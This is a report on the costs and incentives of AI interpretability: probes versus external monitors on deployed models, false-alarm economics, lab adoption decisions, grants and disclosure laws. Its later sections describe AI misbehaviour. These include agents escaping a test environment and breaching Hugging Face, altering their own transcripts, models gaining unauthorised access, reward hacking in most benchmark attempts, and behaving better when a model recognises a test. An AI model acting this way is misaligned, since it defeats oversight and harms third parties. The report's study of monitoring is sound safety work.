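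Other effects could make the penalty smaller. The concept module made up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so tests on tiny models exaggerate the penalty. Weight-sparse models offered a better trade-off between capability and circuit size as they grew wider. Mixture-of-experts models could become more readable if companies keep reducing the share of experts used for each token. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found this tendency in toy models, with little loss of performance, but warned that it may not carry over to large ones.

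A laboratory could measure the trend by training matched pairs of models, one with the interpretable design and one without, at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations. All six runs would cost about $3.6 million, or half that if the laboratory already trains the ordinary versions to plan its larger models. It would then calculate the ratio of the compute the two designs need for equal performance, and check whether that ratio rises or falls as training compute increases.

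## Running monitors on a deployed model

Google, Anthropic and Rakuten run probes on real traffic, scoring each request or answer while the model runs. Running a probe costs very little, but acting on its flags can cost a thousand times as much.

### Why a probe costs so little

A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed to answer the request and would otherwise discard. In the reference case, a linear probe on one layer takes about 32,000 operations per token, and the model's forward pass takes about 19 million times as many.

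An external monitor is a second language model that reads the transcript. It has to run its own forward pass over every token, and it needs more compute if it writes out its reasoning.

Probes used in practice are often larger than a linear probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind research behind probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes pass each activation vector through a small network with two layers of 100 units. Ten "heads" then score the result, and the probe combines the scores across the text. It can keep running totals as new tokens arrive, so the work per token does not grow with the length of the conversation.

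| Monitor for the reference model | Operations per token | Share of the model's forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 32,000 | 0.000005% |
| Probe with a small network, as at Google DeepMind | 3.2 million | 0.0005% |
| External model with 8 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10^10 | 2.7% |
| External model as large as the reference model | 6 × 10^11 | 100% |

A company that rents another company's model usually cannot read its activations. It can run a smaller open model alongside and probe that, but then it pays for the smaller model's forward pass. Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, uses this arrangement to find personal data in text. Goodfire, which built the system, reports that it costs 10 to 500 times less than common setups that use a language model as a judge, with comparable accuracy. Probing the small model scored 96%, compared with 51% for asking the same model for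 a verdict. Rakuten's probes use dictionary features, which handled noisy labels better than other methods in this case, but not in the tests on 113 tasks described earlier.

### Goodfire's prices for Kimi K3

According to Goodfire's figures from October 2026, monitoring Kimi K3 with probes costs about $185 per million exchanges, where an exchange is one request and its answer. A cheap external monitor would cost $5,420, or 29 times as much, and a premium one about $200,000, over 1,000 times as much. The probes caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions, flagged 5.5% of harmless ones and added less than 2% to the model's response time.

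Arithmetic can account for very little of the $185. Even if each exchange were 41,000 tokens long, a probe of Google DeepMind's design would use about 10 cents' worth of H100 time per million exchanges. The rest probably pays for moving activations out of the model, handling the scores, and adding GPUs to offset slightly slower answers.

A buyer will also want to compare the price with the cost of the model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reports that most providers charge $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. The table applies those prices to exchanges of two different lengths.

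| | 2,000 tokens in, 500 out | 40,000 tokens in, 1,000 out |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a million exchanges with Kimi K3 | $13,500 | $135,000 |
| Probe at $185 | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Cheap external monitor at $5,420 | 40% | 4% |
| Premium external monitor at $200,000 | 15 times | 1.5 times |

The second column is probably closer to what Goodfire meant. A premium monitor priced at $5 per million input tokens would cost 20 cents per exchange only if it read 40,000 tokens. In either case, the probe adds less than 2% to the customer's bill.

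### How Goodfire finds a signal to monitor

In September 2026, Goodfire described a similar monitor for reward hacking, which is when a model uses a shortcut to earn the reward in training, or to pass a test, without doing the intended task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 and two other leading open models did this in 50 to 96% of their attempts at three benchmarks for agents. The definition is broad enough to cover reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem.

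The method needs little data or compute. The researchers took two kinds of simple synthetic code examples and subtracted the average activation vector for one kind from the average for the other. This difference in means is a direction in activation space, and a new token's score is the dot product of its activation vector with that direction.

A direction found this way might reflect only an accidental feature of the synthetic code, so the researchers searched ordinary internet text for the passages that scored highest on it. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another about an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither resembles a coding exercise, which is good evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a measure.

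Goodfire reports that its probes caught cheating that a language model missed when reading the agent's written reasoning. During training, a company could use the probes to stop a run in which the model is cheating, or to find faulty tasks that reward cheating. The probes are cheap enough to score every attempt, but Goodfire considers a second language model too slow and expensive for this.

### Accuracy in Google DeepMind's tests

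Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed public comparison of probes and external monitors on realistic traffic. They compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations with Flash itself, prompted to classify the same requests. The probe they selected averages its scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average.

| | Selected probe | Simple linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
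|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests flagged | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26% | 63% | 13.5% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.64% | 6.18% | 2.04% |

In the overall error, a flag on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all traffic is harmless. The selected probe had an overall error close to Flash's at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

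The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over the whole text, so a few harmful sentences among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code barely change the result. Training on long prompts fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive. The better design was similarly accurate when trained only on short examples.

The same probe flagged ten times as many harmless security questions as ordinary requests, so a false-alarm rate such as Goodfire's 5.5% means little without a description of the harmless sessions in the test. A security company's customers would set off far more false alarms than the general public.

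There is some evidence that probes can outperform external monitors. In preliminary experiments, *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield et al., 2025) found that probes recognised harmful prompts better than three language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. But those models were small or old even then, and a current premium monitor would probably do much better.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a second model

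A company can combine the two by letting the probe screen everything and sending only suspicious exchanges to an external monitor. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study from 2025, write the cost as

total cost = cost of the first stage + f × cost of the second stage,

where f is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage passes on. They use 0.1% of the main model's compute as an illustrative cost for a probe and 25% for their largest separate classifier. If the probe passes on 5.5% of exchanges, the total is 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%. Only those exchanges have to wait for a second opinion.

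The first version of Anthropic's production monitoring system, which used separate classifiers for requests and answers, increased compute costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new version would add about 1% to compute costs on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, and that it refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the new version would reduce monitoring costs from $237 million to about $10 million.

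Other published figures are consistent with that 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation used about 50% more compute than the first version, which would be roughly 36% of the model's compute. The final system uses less than one-fortieth as much as that single classifier, or about 0.9% of the model's compute. It also uses one-eighth as much as a two-stage system without probes, so the probes account for a large part of the saving. According to United Nations University's summary of the work, *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, which happens to match Goodfire's false-alarm rate.

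Google DeepMind's combination of a probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Kramár and colleagues report in one place that 8% of requests were sent to Flash and in another that about 3% were. A company whose requests are all of similar length should therefore expect to pay 12 to 33 times less than it would for Flash alone.

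### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a company monitors a million sessions using a probe with Goodfire's error rates, and one session in 10,000 is malicious. The probe catches 93 of the 100 malicious sessions and flags about 55,000 harmless ones, or about 590 false alarms for every real case. At five minutes per session and $50 an hour, reviewing them takes 4,600 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person, and costs $229,000.

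The probe itself costs $185 if each session is a single exchange. An agent's session could easily contain 100 exchanges, which would raise the cost to $18,500. That is still far less than the review costs.

Few companies would have people check every flag. The next table shows what happens if a premium external monitor checks the flagged sessions first, again with one exchange per session. It assumes that the premium monitor clears 99% of harmless sessions.

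| Arrangement, per million sessions | Monitoring | Human review of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, then people | $185 | $229,000 | $229,000 |
| Probe, then premium monitor, then people | $11,200 | $2,300 | $13,500 |
| Premium monitor on everything, then people | $200,000 | $42,000 | $242,000 |

The 99% figure is optimistic for the second arrangement, because harmless sessions that set off the probe are likely to set off the external monitor too. If it cleared only 90% of them, the total would rise to about $34,000, still much less than either alternative. The drawback is that either stage can miss an attack. If the premium monitor flagged 90% of the malicious sessions it received, the system would catch 84% overall.

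Raising the probe's threshold also reduces false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their previous weight in setting the threshold, their selected probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary requests instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.7% of short attack requests, about twice as many as before. At the same review rates, the reduction in false alarms would save about $20,000 per million requests.

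A company can avoid human review by blocking flagged requests automatically, but then customers will have some harmless requests refused. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, the system would wrongly refuse 500 of every million harmless requests. With a probe that flags 5.5%, it would refuse 55,000, which would be unacceptable for most products.

False alarms matter much less when the behaviour is common. If a model cheats in half of its training runs, about 94% of the flags from a monitor with a 93% catch rate and a 5.5% false-alarm rate are correct. A laboratory could act on such flags automatically and have people check only a sample.

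### Labels and new model versions

Kramár and colleagues trained on only 3,175 examples, of which 1,928 were short attack requests that security experts had selected and labelled. Labelling those requests would cost about $16,000 at five minutes each and $100 an hour. Synthetic examples are cheaper. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had Claude models write about 70,000 prompts from a written description of what to allow and forbid. If each prompt took 1,000 tokens to write, Kimi K3 could produce as many for about $1,050 at its current price, though someone would still have to write the description and check a sample.

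Testing a probe takes more harmless data than training it. Google DeepMind's main test of ordinary traffic used 33,132 requests. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a probe would flag about 17 of them, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. With 1,000 requests, it would flag an average of 0.5, too few to distinguish an excellent monitor from one with several times as many false alarms.

As with a dictionary, the company has to retrain the probe for each new version of the model, but it can keep the labelled text. Running the reference model over 3,175 examples of 10,000 tokens each takes about 11 H100 hours and costs $31. The activations from one layer take up about a terabyte, which costs $20 a month to store. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing them because it makes trying new probe designs much faster.

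Long prompts again cost more. Google DeepMind's test included 812 harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Running the reference model over them would cost about $700 by the usual rule, but roughly $4,000 if we include the computation for ordinary attention, which is significant at that length. Staff time will probably cost more still. An engineer working for two weeks at $100 an hour costs $8,000 for each version and each monitored behaviour.

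For a service with a million single-exchange sessions a day and four model versions a year, monitoring one behaviour would cost about $5 million in the first year:

| Item | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Running the probe | $68,000 |
| Premium monitor on flagged sessions | $4.0 million |
| Human review of remaining false alarms | $840,000 |
| Expert labels | $16,000 |
| Retraining and testing for four versions | about $50,000 |

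The premium monitor is the obvious place to save money. Using the cheap external monitor for the second stage instead would reduce the cost of that stage to about $110,000. This would be worthwhile even if people had to review up to five times as many false alarms, provided the cheap monitor caught as many real attacks.

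## Judging whether a laboratory will pay

In the reference case, interpretability can cost anything from about $30 of compute, to retrain a probe, to billions of dollars for a weight-sparse model. Whether a company pays depends on what it gets in return and on how much ground it loses to competitors. A simple test covers both. A laboratory will adopt a method if

private gain > direct cost + (weeks of delay × value of a week's lead).

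The private gain is whatever the company gets from the method, such as fewer faulty training runs, less damage from accidents, or customers who would otherwise buy elsewhere. Benefits to the public count only if some of them come back to the company. The gain need not be financial. Mowshowitz (2026) often criticizes Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* but credits it with some good decisions that came at substantial cost, so a budget may also reflect what a company's leaders and staff care about.

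An interpretability method is valuable to a laboratory only for what it adds over cheaper methods. A dictionary that catches a problem adds very little if an ordinary monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would also catch it.

### Converting extra compute into delay

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A laboratory can then reach a given level of ability with a sixth of the compute it would have needed a year earlier. Suppose an interpretability method multiplies the compute needed by p. If the laboratory cannot get more compute, it has to wait for better algorithms to make up the difference, which takes

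delay in years = ln p / ln 6.

For a 20% surcharge, p is 1.2 and the delay is 0.18 / 1.79, or about 0.1 years. The table also shows the delay if efficiency improves slower or faster than Ho and colleagues estimated.

| Compute needed | Sixfold gains a year | Threefold gains | Twelvefold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 times | 6 days | 10 days | 4 days |
| 1.2 times | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 4 weeks |
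| 2 times | 4.6 months | 7.6 months | 3.3 months |
| 100 times | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 2.8 years |

The last two rows show the estimated range for weight-sparse models. A company that sold such a model would stay two and a half to four years behind its competitors for as long as the penalty lasted, because they would benefit from better algorithms too.

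The conversion is least reliable for small surcharges, because a company has other ways to make up the difference. It could rent 20% more GPUs, for about $33 million in the reference case, or train for 20% longer. For a 90-day run, that would add 18 days, about half the delay in the table. Neither option is realistic for a hundredfold surcharge.

When the penalty is large, the main problem with the formula is its assumption that new algorithms help an interpretable design as much as an ordinary one. Engineers develop most new algorithms for ordinary models, and some may not work with sparse weights. The formula also covers only training. A weight-sparse model needs more compute for every customer request too, so the company would still bear the penalty after training ended.

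Dictionaries and probes need not delay a release, since they leave the model unchanged. A company can train them on separate GPUs and release the model in the meantime. They do cause a delay if the release has to wait for the results, or if the work takes GPUs away from training. By the same formula, moving 20% of a fixed stock of GPUs to interpretability, which leaves 80% for training, delays the model by about six and a half weeks.

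### The value of a lead

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June 2026, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but said the lead could be fleeting, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. A five-week delay would leave a company in front if it led by two months, but behind if it led by only two weeks. Business customers may also be slow to switch, which would make a short delay less harmful.

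No company publishes the value of a week's lead, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose a company has revenue of $50 billion a year, a tenth of that revenue depends on having the latest model, and half of that tenth is profit. A delay then costs $2.5 billion a year, or about $48 million a week.

| Method in the reference case | Direct cost | Delay | Cost including the lost lead |
|---|---|---|---|
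| Monitoring one behaviour for a year | $5 million | none | $5 million |
| Cross-layer transcoder, with trials and repeats | $12 million | none | $12 million |
| 100 million features on every layer, using extra GPUs | $32 million | none | $32 million |
| The same dictionaries, using GPUs taken from training | $32 million | 5 weeks | $275 million |
| Interpretable architecture with a 20% surcharge | $33 million | 5 weeks | $290 million |
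| Weight-sparse model with a hundredfold penalty | $16 billion | 2.6 years | $23 billion |

The last figure is probably far too low, because a company that fell two and a half years behind would lose much more than a tenth of its sales.

For the 20% surcharge, the delay costs almost eight times as much as the compute. A company might therefore readily spend $32 million on dictionaries but refuse an architecture with nearly the same direct cost.

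The same calculation can include the benefit of avoiding accidents. If a serious incident would cost the company $1 billion, a method that lowers the yearly chance of one by a percentage point is worth $10 million a year. That would pay for the monitor twice over, or for most of the cross-layer transcoder. The interpretable architecture would have to lower the yearly chance by 29 percentage points to justify its 20% surcharge through accident prevention alone.

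### Why two companies may both skip a useful method

A method can fail this test at every company even though all would be better off if everyone used it. Suppose companies A and B are each considering the architecture with the 20% surcharge. Using it costs about $30 million, and a company that adopts it alone loses $250 million of business to the other. An accident at either company would damage the reputation of both, so when either one adopts the architecture, A and B each gain $100 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

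| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A: +170, B: +170 | A: −180, B: +350 |
| **A skips** | A: +350, B: −180 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B adopts the method, A makes $350 million by skipping it and $170 million by adopting it. If B skips it, A loses $180 million by adopting it and nothing by skipping it. Whatever B does, A does better by skipping the method, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip the method and gain nothing, although each would make $170 million if both adopted it.

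The outcome depends mainly on the length of the delay. With a surcharge of 6% instead of 20%, a company adopting the method alone would pay about $10 million for compute and lose $81 million of business. The total, about $91 million, is less than the $100 million it gains from its own adoption, so both companies would adopt the method without any agreement. Both would also buy the monitor, which costs $5 million and causes no delay, if it reduced accidents as much as the method does.

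Real companies can sometimes do better than the table suggests, because they compete for years and can respond to each other. But an agreement works only if each company can check that the other is keeping it, and outsiders cannot easily tell how a company trains its models. If there is a third competitor, A and B would still lose business to it even if they had an agreement with each other.

### Why the laboratories changed their priorities

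The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain whole models. The reasons they give are mostly about how useful that work was, rather than about competition making it unaffordable.

Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda in September 2025, Wiblin said interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that it would have learned more by testing them on practical tasks than by improving their reconstruction scores. It also saw no sign that the autoencoders' errors would go away.

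The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and chooses a task where it can measure progress. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops something more complicated only if those fail. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but they aim to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would confirm their findings. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if highly capable AI arrives in two to five years.

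In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for tying research to measurable safety problems. The main example is Anthropic's check of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better when it recognised a test. Subtracting a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations raised the measured rate of misbehaviour from zero to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionaries did no better.

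The case easily passes the adoption test. Running the reference model on two 1,000-token prompts would cost less than a cent, although the researchers' time would cost far more. The company learned that one of its main safety tests was giving the wrong result, which a laboratory would want to know even if it cared only about its reputation.

Google DeepMind's team acknowledged some progress on interpretable architectures but saw no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for frontier models. It did not rule out that ambitious research could succeed with more time and money, but it concluded that an additional researcher would be better used elsewhere.

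Anthropic's team announced its own change on December 3, 2026, and Lindsey's reasons have more to do with rising demand. Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As reading a model's text becomes less reliable, reading its activations becomes more useful. Anthropic also needs to explain to the public why its models misbehaved in particular incidents, and wants to predict how training will affect future models.

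Most of this work should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, a much shorter period than Google DeepMind's ten years. But Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

Some researchers worry that the field is fitting its ambitions to the companies' budgets. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader complained that much of AI safety research had stopped trying to solve the underlying problem, and quoted another researcher who mostly works on measures that companies could adopt on a low budget. Others replied that small improvements could greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress happens that way.

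If researchers mainly develop cheap methods, laboratories will mainly buy cheap methods, so their purchases don't show how much they would be willing to pay. Nobody has yet offered a laboratory an expensive method that clearly explains a frontier model, so laboratories' willingness to buy one is untested.

### Demand after security incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire while staff were trying to understand that summer's security breaches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took part in the talks.

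At $5 billion, Goodfire would cost as much as training the reference model about 30 times, or as much as about 400 cross-layer transcoders with their trials and repeats. A buyer would get Goodfire's researchers, software and business with other customers, and would keep all of these from competitors, so OpenAI's paying that price wouldn't show that it would spend $5 billion on interpreting its models. Keeping them from competitors could be a significant motive, because Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors.

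In November 2026, OpenAI announced a smaller role for Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names it as one of four outside organisations that will work inside OpenAI to assess its systems. The four can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This arrangement should cost OpenAI much less than buying Goodfire, and OpenAI can end it more easily.

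The talks suggest that incidents increase demand for interpretability, but the official investigations are less encouraging. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the 91-page report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them. OpenAI's own 51-page report did not mention them either. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Someone at OpenAI may have examined the model's activations without reporting it, but the published conclusions are based on text.

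OpenAI also said that its existing monitor for written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. If so, OpenAI could have prevented the breach without reading any activations. The incident was therefore a better argument for switching on that monitor than for paying for a new one.

The transcripts give some reason to want a second source of evidence. METR found that the agents had looked into ways to alter or delete their transcripts, and had altered parts of about 7% of those it evaluated. The changes were all small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. An agent that rewrites its transcript does not change activations that the company has already saved.

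To use that evidence to investigate incidents, a company mainly has to decide in advance to keep the models its researchers use and to store them securely. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Storage cost is unlikely to be the reason. At 2 bytes per parameter, the reference model's weights take up 600 gigabytes, which cost about $12 a month to store at the cloud price used earlier.

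Anthropic's response to its own incidents also went beyond interpretability. On July 30, it reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and on August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes better containment and monitoring, new practices for outside evaluators, a planned review by METR and early research into how misbehaviour arises. Interpretability got some of the attention, since Lindsey's team took part in the investigations, but a company that has just had a breach has many other things to fix, several of them simpler.

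### Published budgets and OpenAI's 20% pledge

Outsiders know very little about what laboratories spend on interpretability. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's registration statement for its planned share sale became public in October 2026, but such filings are a poor guide to spending on one research area. US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development spending, not to break it down by team.

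Research papers give a rough idea of staffing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, lists 20 authors. If each of them cost the company $1 million a year and worked on the project for three months, the staff alone cost $5 million. Salaries could easily take up more of an interpretability budget than compute, so a company can make a serious commitment without using many GPUs.

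The best-known public commitment was OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on making highly capable AI safe, over the next four years. It set up a team for this, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Later that month, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%.

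The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% referred to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. Suppose OpenAI's compute tripled every year while the team got a fifth of the first year's amount each year. Over four years, OpenAI would have a total of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 times its first year's compute, and the team would get 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 times, or 2% of the total.

If the reporting is right, OpenAI failed to keep even this smaller promise. The adoption test suggests a plausible reason: in the first year, a fifth of the compute would have been worth about six and a half weeks of progress, while the benefits of the research were distant and would have gone partly to other companies. Leaders also disagreed about priorities at the time, so competition may not be the whole explanation. A general promise of compute is weak evidence of future spending unless outsiders can check it.

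### What companies pay for without outside pressure

This record has two plausible readings. The optimistic one is that companies need interpretability to build and sell good products, so they will pay for more of it as models become harder to check. The other is that they will pay only for cheap methods with quick returns, while methods that slow down a product will remain research projects.

Debugging gives the best support for the optimistic reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into ordinary text. The method trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation vector in words and the other to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not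 mention this. Other methods supported these findings.

In the reference case, the two copies this method uses have 600 billion parameters between them, slightly more than the 16-million-feature dictionary for one layer. Writing a 100-token description takes about 100 times as much compute as the reference model used on the token being described. The tool is therefore too expensive to run on all traffic but affordable for an audit. Once it is trained, describing 100,000 activation vectors would take about 3 H100 hours at half of peak speed, or $10. Agents that used it also did better than other approaches on a benchmark that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without that model's training data.

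Laboratories have also paid for research with no obvious commercial return. Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for free, although storing the data for them would cost $2.2 million a month at ordinary cloud prices. That work covered small open models and did not delay a frontier product, so it shows that a large company will pay millions for interpretability, but not that it will accept a delay.

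Evidence of demand from regulated customers is thinner. Rakuten pays for probes that find personal data, which it has legal as well as commercial reasons to protect. US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for each decision, but they can get those reasons by using a simpler model for credit decisions. They don't need an account of everything a chatbot has learned. Customers like these create a market for narrow tools and perhaps for audits, but much less of one for complete dictionaries.

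For expensive methods, the record so far fits the second reading better. Laboratories run probes on real traffic because probes cost almost nothing. They fund dictionaries, circuit tracing and audit tools at a scale that does not disrupt training their main models. The interpretable designs described earlier come from research models or from Guide Labs, which is not competing at the frontier. There seems to be no public case of a leading laboratory accepting a weaker or later product to make it easier to interpret.

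The two readings differ most about methods that cost tens of millions of dollars but cause no delay, such as dictionaries with 100 million features on every layer. A company could easily afford them, so if it doesn't buy them, it probably expects little benefit. Better evidence that dictionaries find serious problems could persuade it to buy them at the same price. If Cammarata is right that researchers can study neurons directly, the price may also fall, since describing every neuron in the reference model would cost between $2 million and $10 million. Persuading a company to adopt an architecture with a 20% surcharge would be harder, because the benefits would have to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company itself, or its competitors would have to accept the same delay.

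## Public money and rules that could change the choice

Governments, foundations and insurers can change the result of the adoption test by lowering what a company pays for interpretability, raising what it gains, or making its competitors accept the same delay. Funding does little to offset the losses from delay. If a government paid the whole compute bill for the architecture with the 20% surcharge, the company would save $33 million but still lose about $257 million of business while its model was late.

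### Grants, shared compute and prizes

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the US military's research agency. *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's guide for university teams that want to take part, justifies public funding on the grounds that AI companies neglect some national security problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. The programme offers universities access to frontier-scale compute and models. Taxpayers would therefore pay for the early research, and DARPA hopes that companies will later invest in whatever works.

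The guide says that interpretability methods "do not currently scale", and one of its five interpretability challenges is to automate them. Another is to find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions. But a third is to explain failures without any access to the model's internals, and a fourth is about evaluating AI systems for science. A budget line for interpretability may therefore pay for much work that doesn't involve examining a model's internals.

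The UK's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems follow human intentions, of which interpretability is only one part. It began in July 2025 with £15 million. The AI Security Institute, the government body that runs it, later added £12 million and announced the first 60 grants. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists typical funding of £50,000 to £1 million per project. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that up to £5 million in cloud computing credits is also available.

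Some of this money comes from the laboratories. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic is another funder. Researchers probably have more freedom than they would with a direct grant from OpenAI, though a programme that relies on laboratory money may be reluctant to fund work that embarrasses its donors.

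Foundations offer similar sums. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, including more transparent architectures. The table compares these sums with the costs in the reference case, converting pounds at $1.30.

| Source of money | Amount | Roughly what it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest typical Alignment Project grant | $1.3 million | Five single-layer dictionaries with 16 million features |
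| Alignment Project cloud credits | $6.5 million | One cross-layer transcoder, without trials or repeats |
| Whole Alignment Project | $35 million | Dictionaries with 100 million features on every layer |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 offer | $40 million | A quarter of the reference model's training |

The whole Alignment Project could thus pay for one ambitious set of dictionaries, with almost nothing left for labels or staff. The Information reported a price of over $5 billion for Goodfire, about 140 times as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

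Grants are better suited to developing methods than to applying them. A method that works on a small model costs little to test, and once a team publishes it, every laboratory can use it. Applying it to Claude or GPT-6 requires the weights, which no grant can buy. Funding can also stop between rounds, which makes it hard to keep a team of engineers together. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

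Shared compute partly solves the access problem because it can run open-weight models. The US National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University is building with $9 million from the National Science Foundation, hosts such models and lets researchers read and change their activations remotely. Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, which would fill the memory of 70 H100s. Renting those GPUs would cost $1.8 million a year, so the whole $9 million would keep one model of that size available for five years.

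More general programmes may also help. Since 2024, the National Science Foundation has piloted a national AI research resource that gives researchers compute and data (House Science Committee, 2026). California's SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the University of California, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but the plan takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Interpretability researchers have to compete with every other field for time on either system.

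A prize pays only for success, so the sponsor does not need to know in advance which team or method is best. The AI Action Plan proposes something close to a prize, "AI Hackathons", which Breaking Defense describes as open invitations to outside experts. But entrants bear the cost of failure. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning $10 million can expect $2 million on average, so it will not spend $12 million on a transcoder to compete. Prizes of that size will mostly attract people working on probes, neurons and other cheap methods.

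### What SB 53 and the EU code require

Complying with disclosure rules takes a company some staff time, and disclosure may harm its reputation if its practices look bad. SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the official digest on CalMatters. The law firm Latham & Watkins says they must also publish reports on new frontier models, summarising their risk assessments and any third-party evaluations.

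The law does not require anyone to examine a model's internals. It lists ten topics for the framework, including risk thresholds, outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights, but interpretability is not among them. A company can mention any dictionaries it trains, but it does not have to cover interpretability.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law sets no minimum for the promises a company makes. A company could write that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and it could drop a promise by publishing a new policy. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a twelfth of the cost of a cross-layer transcoder, including trials and repeats.

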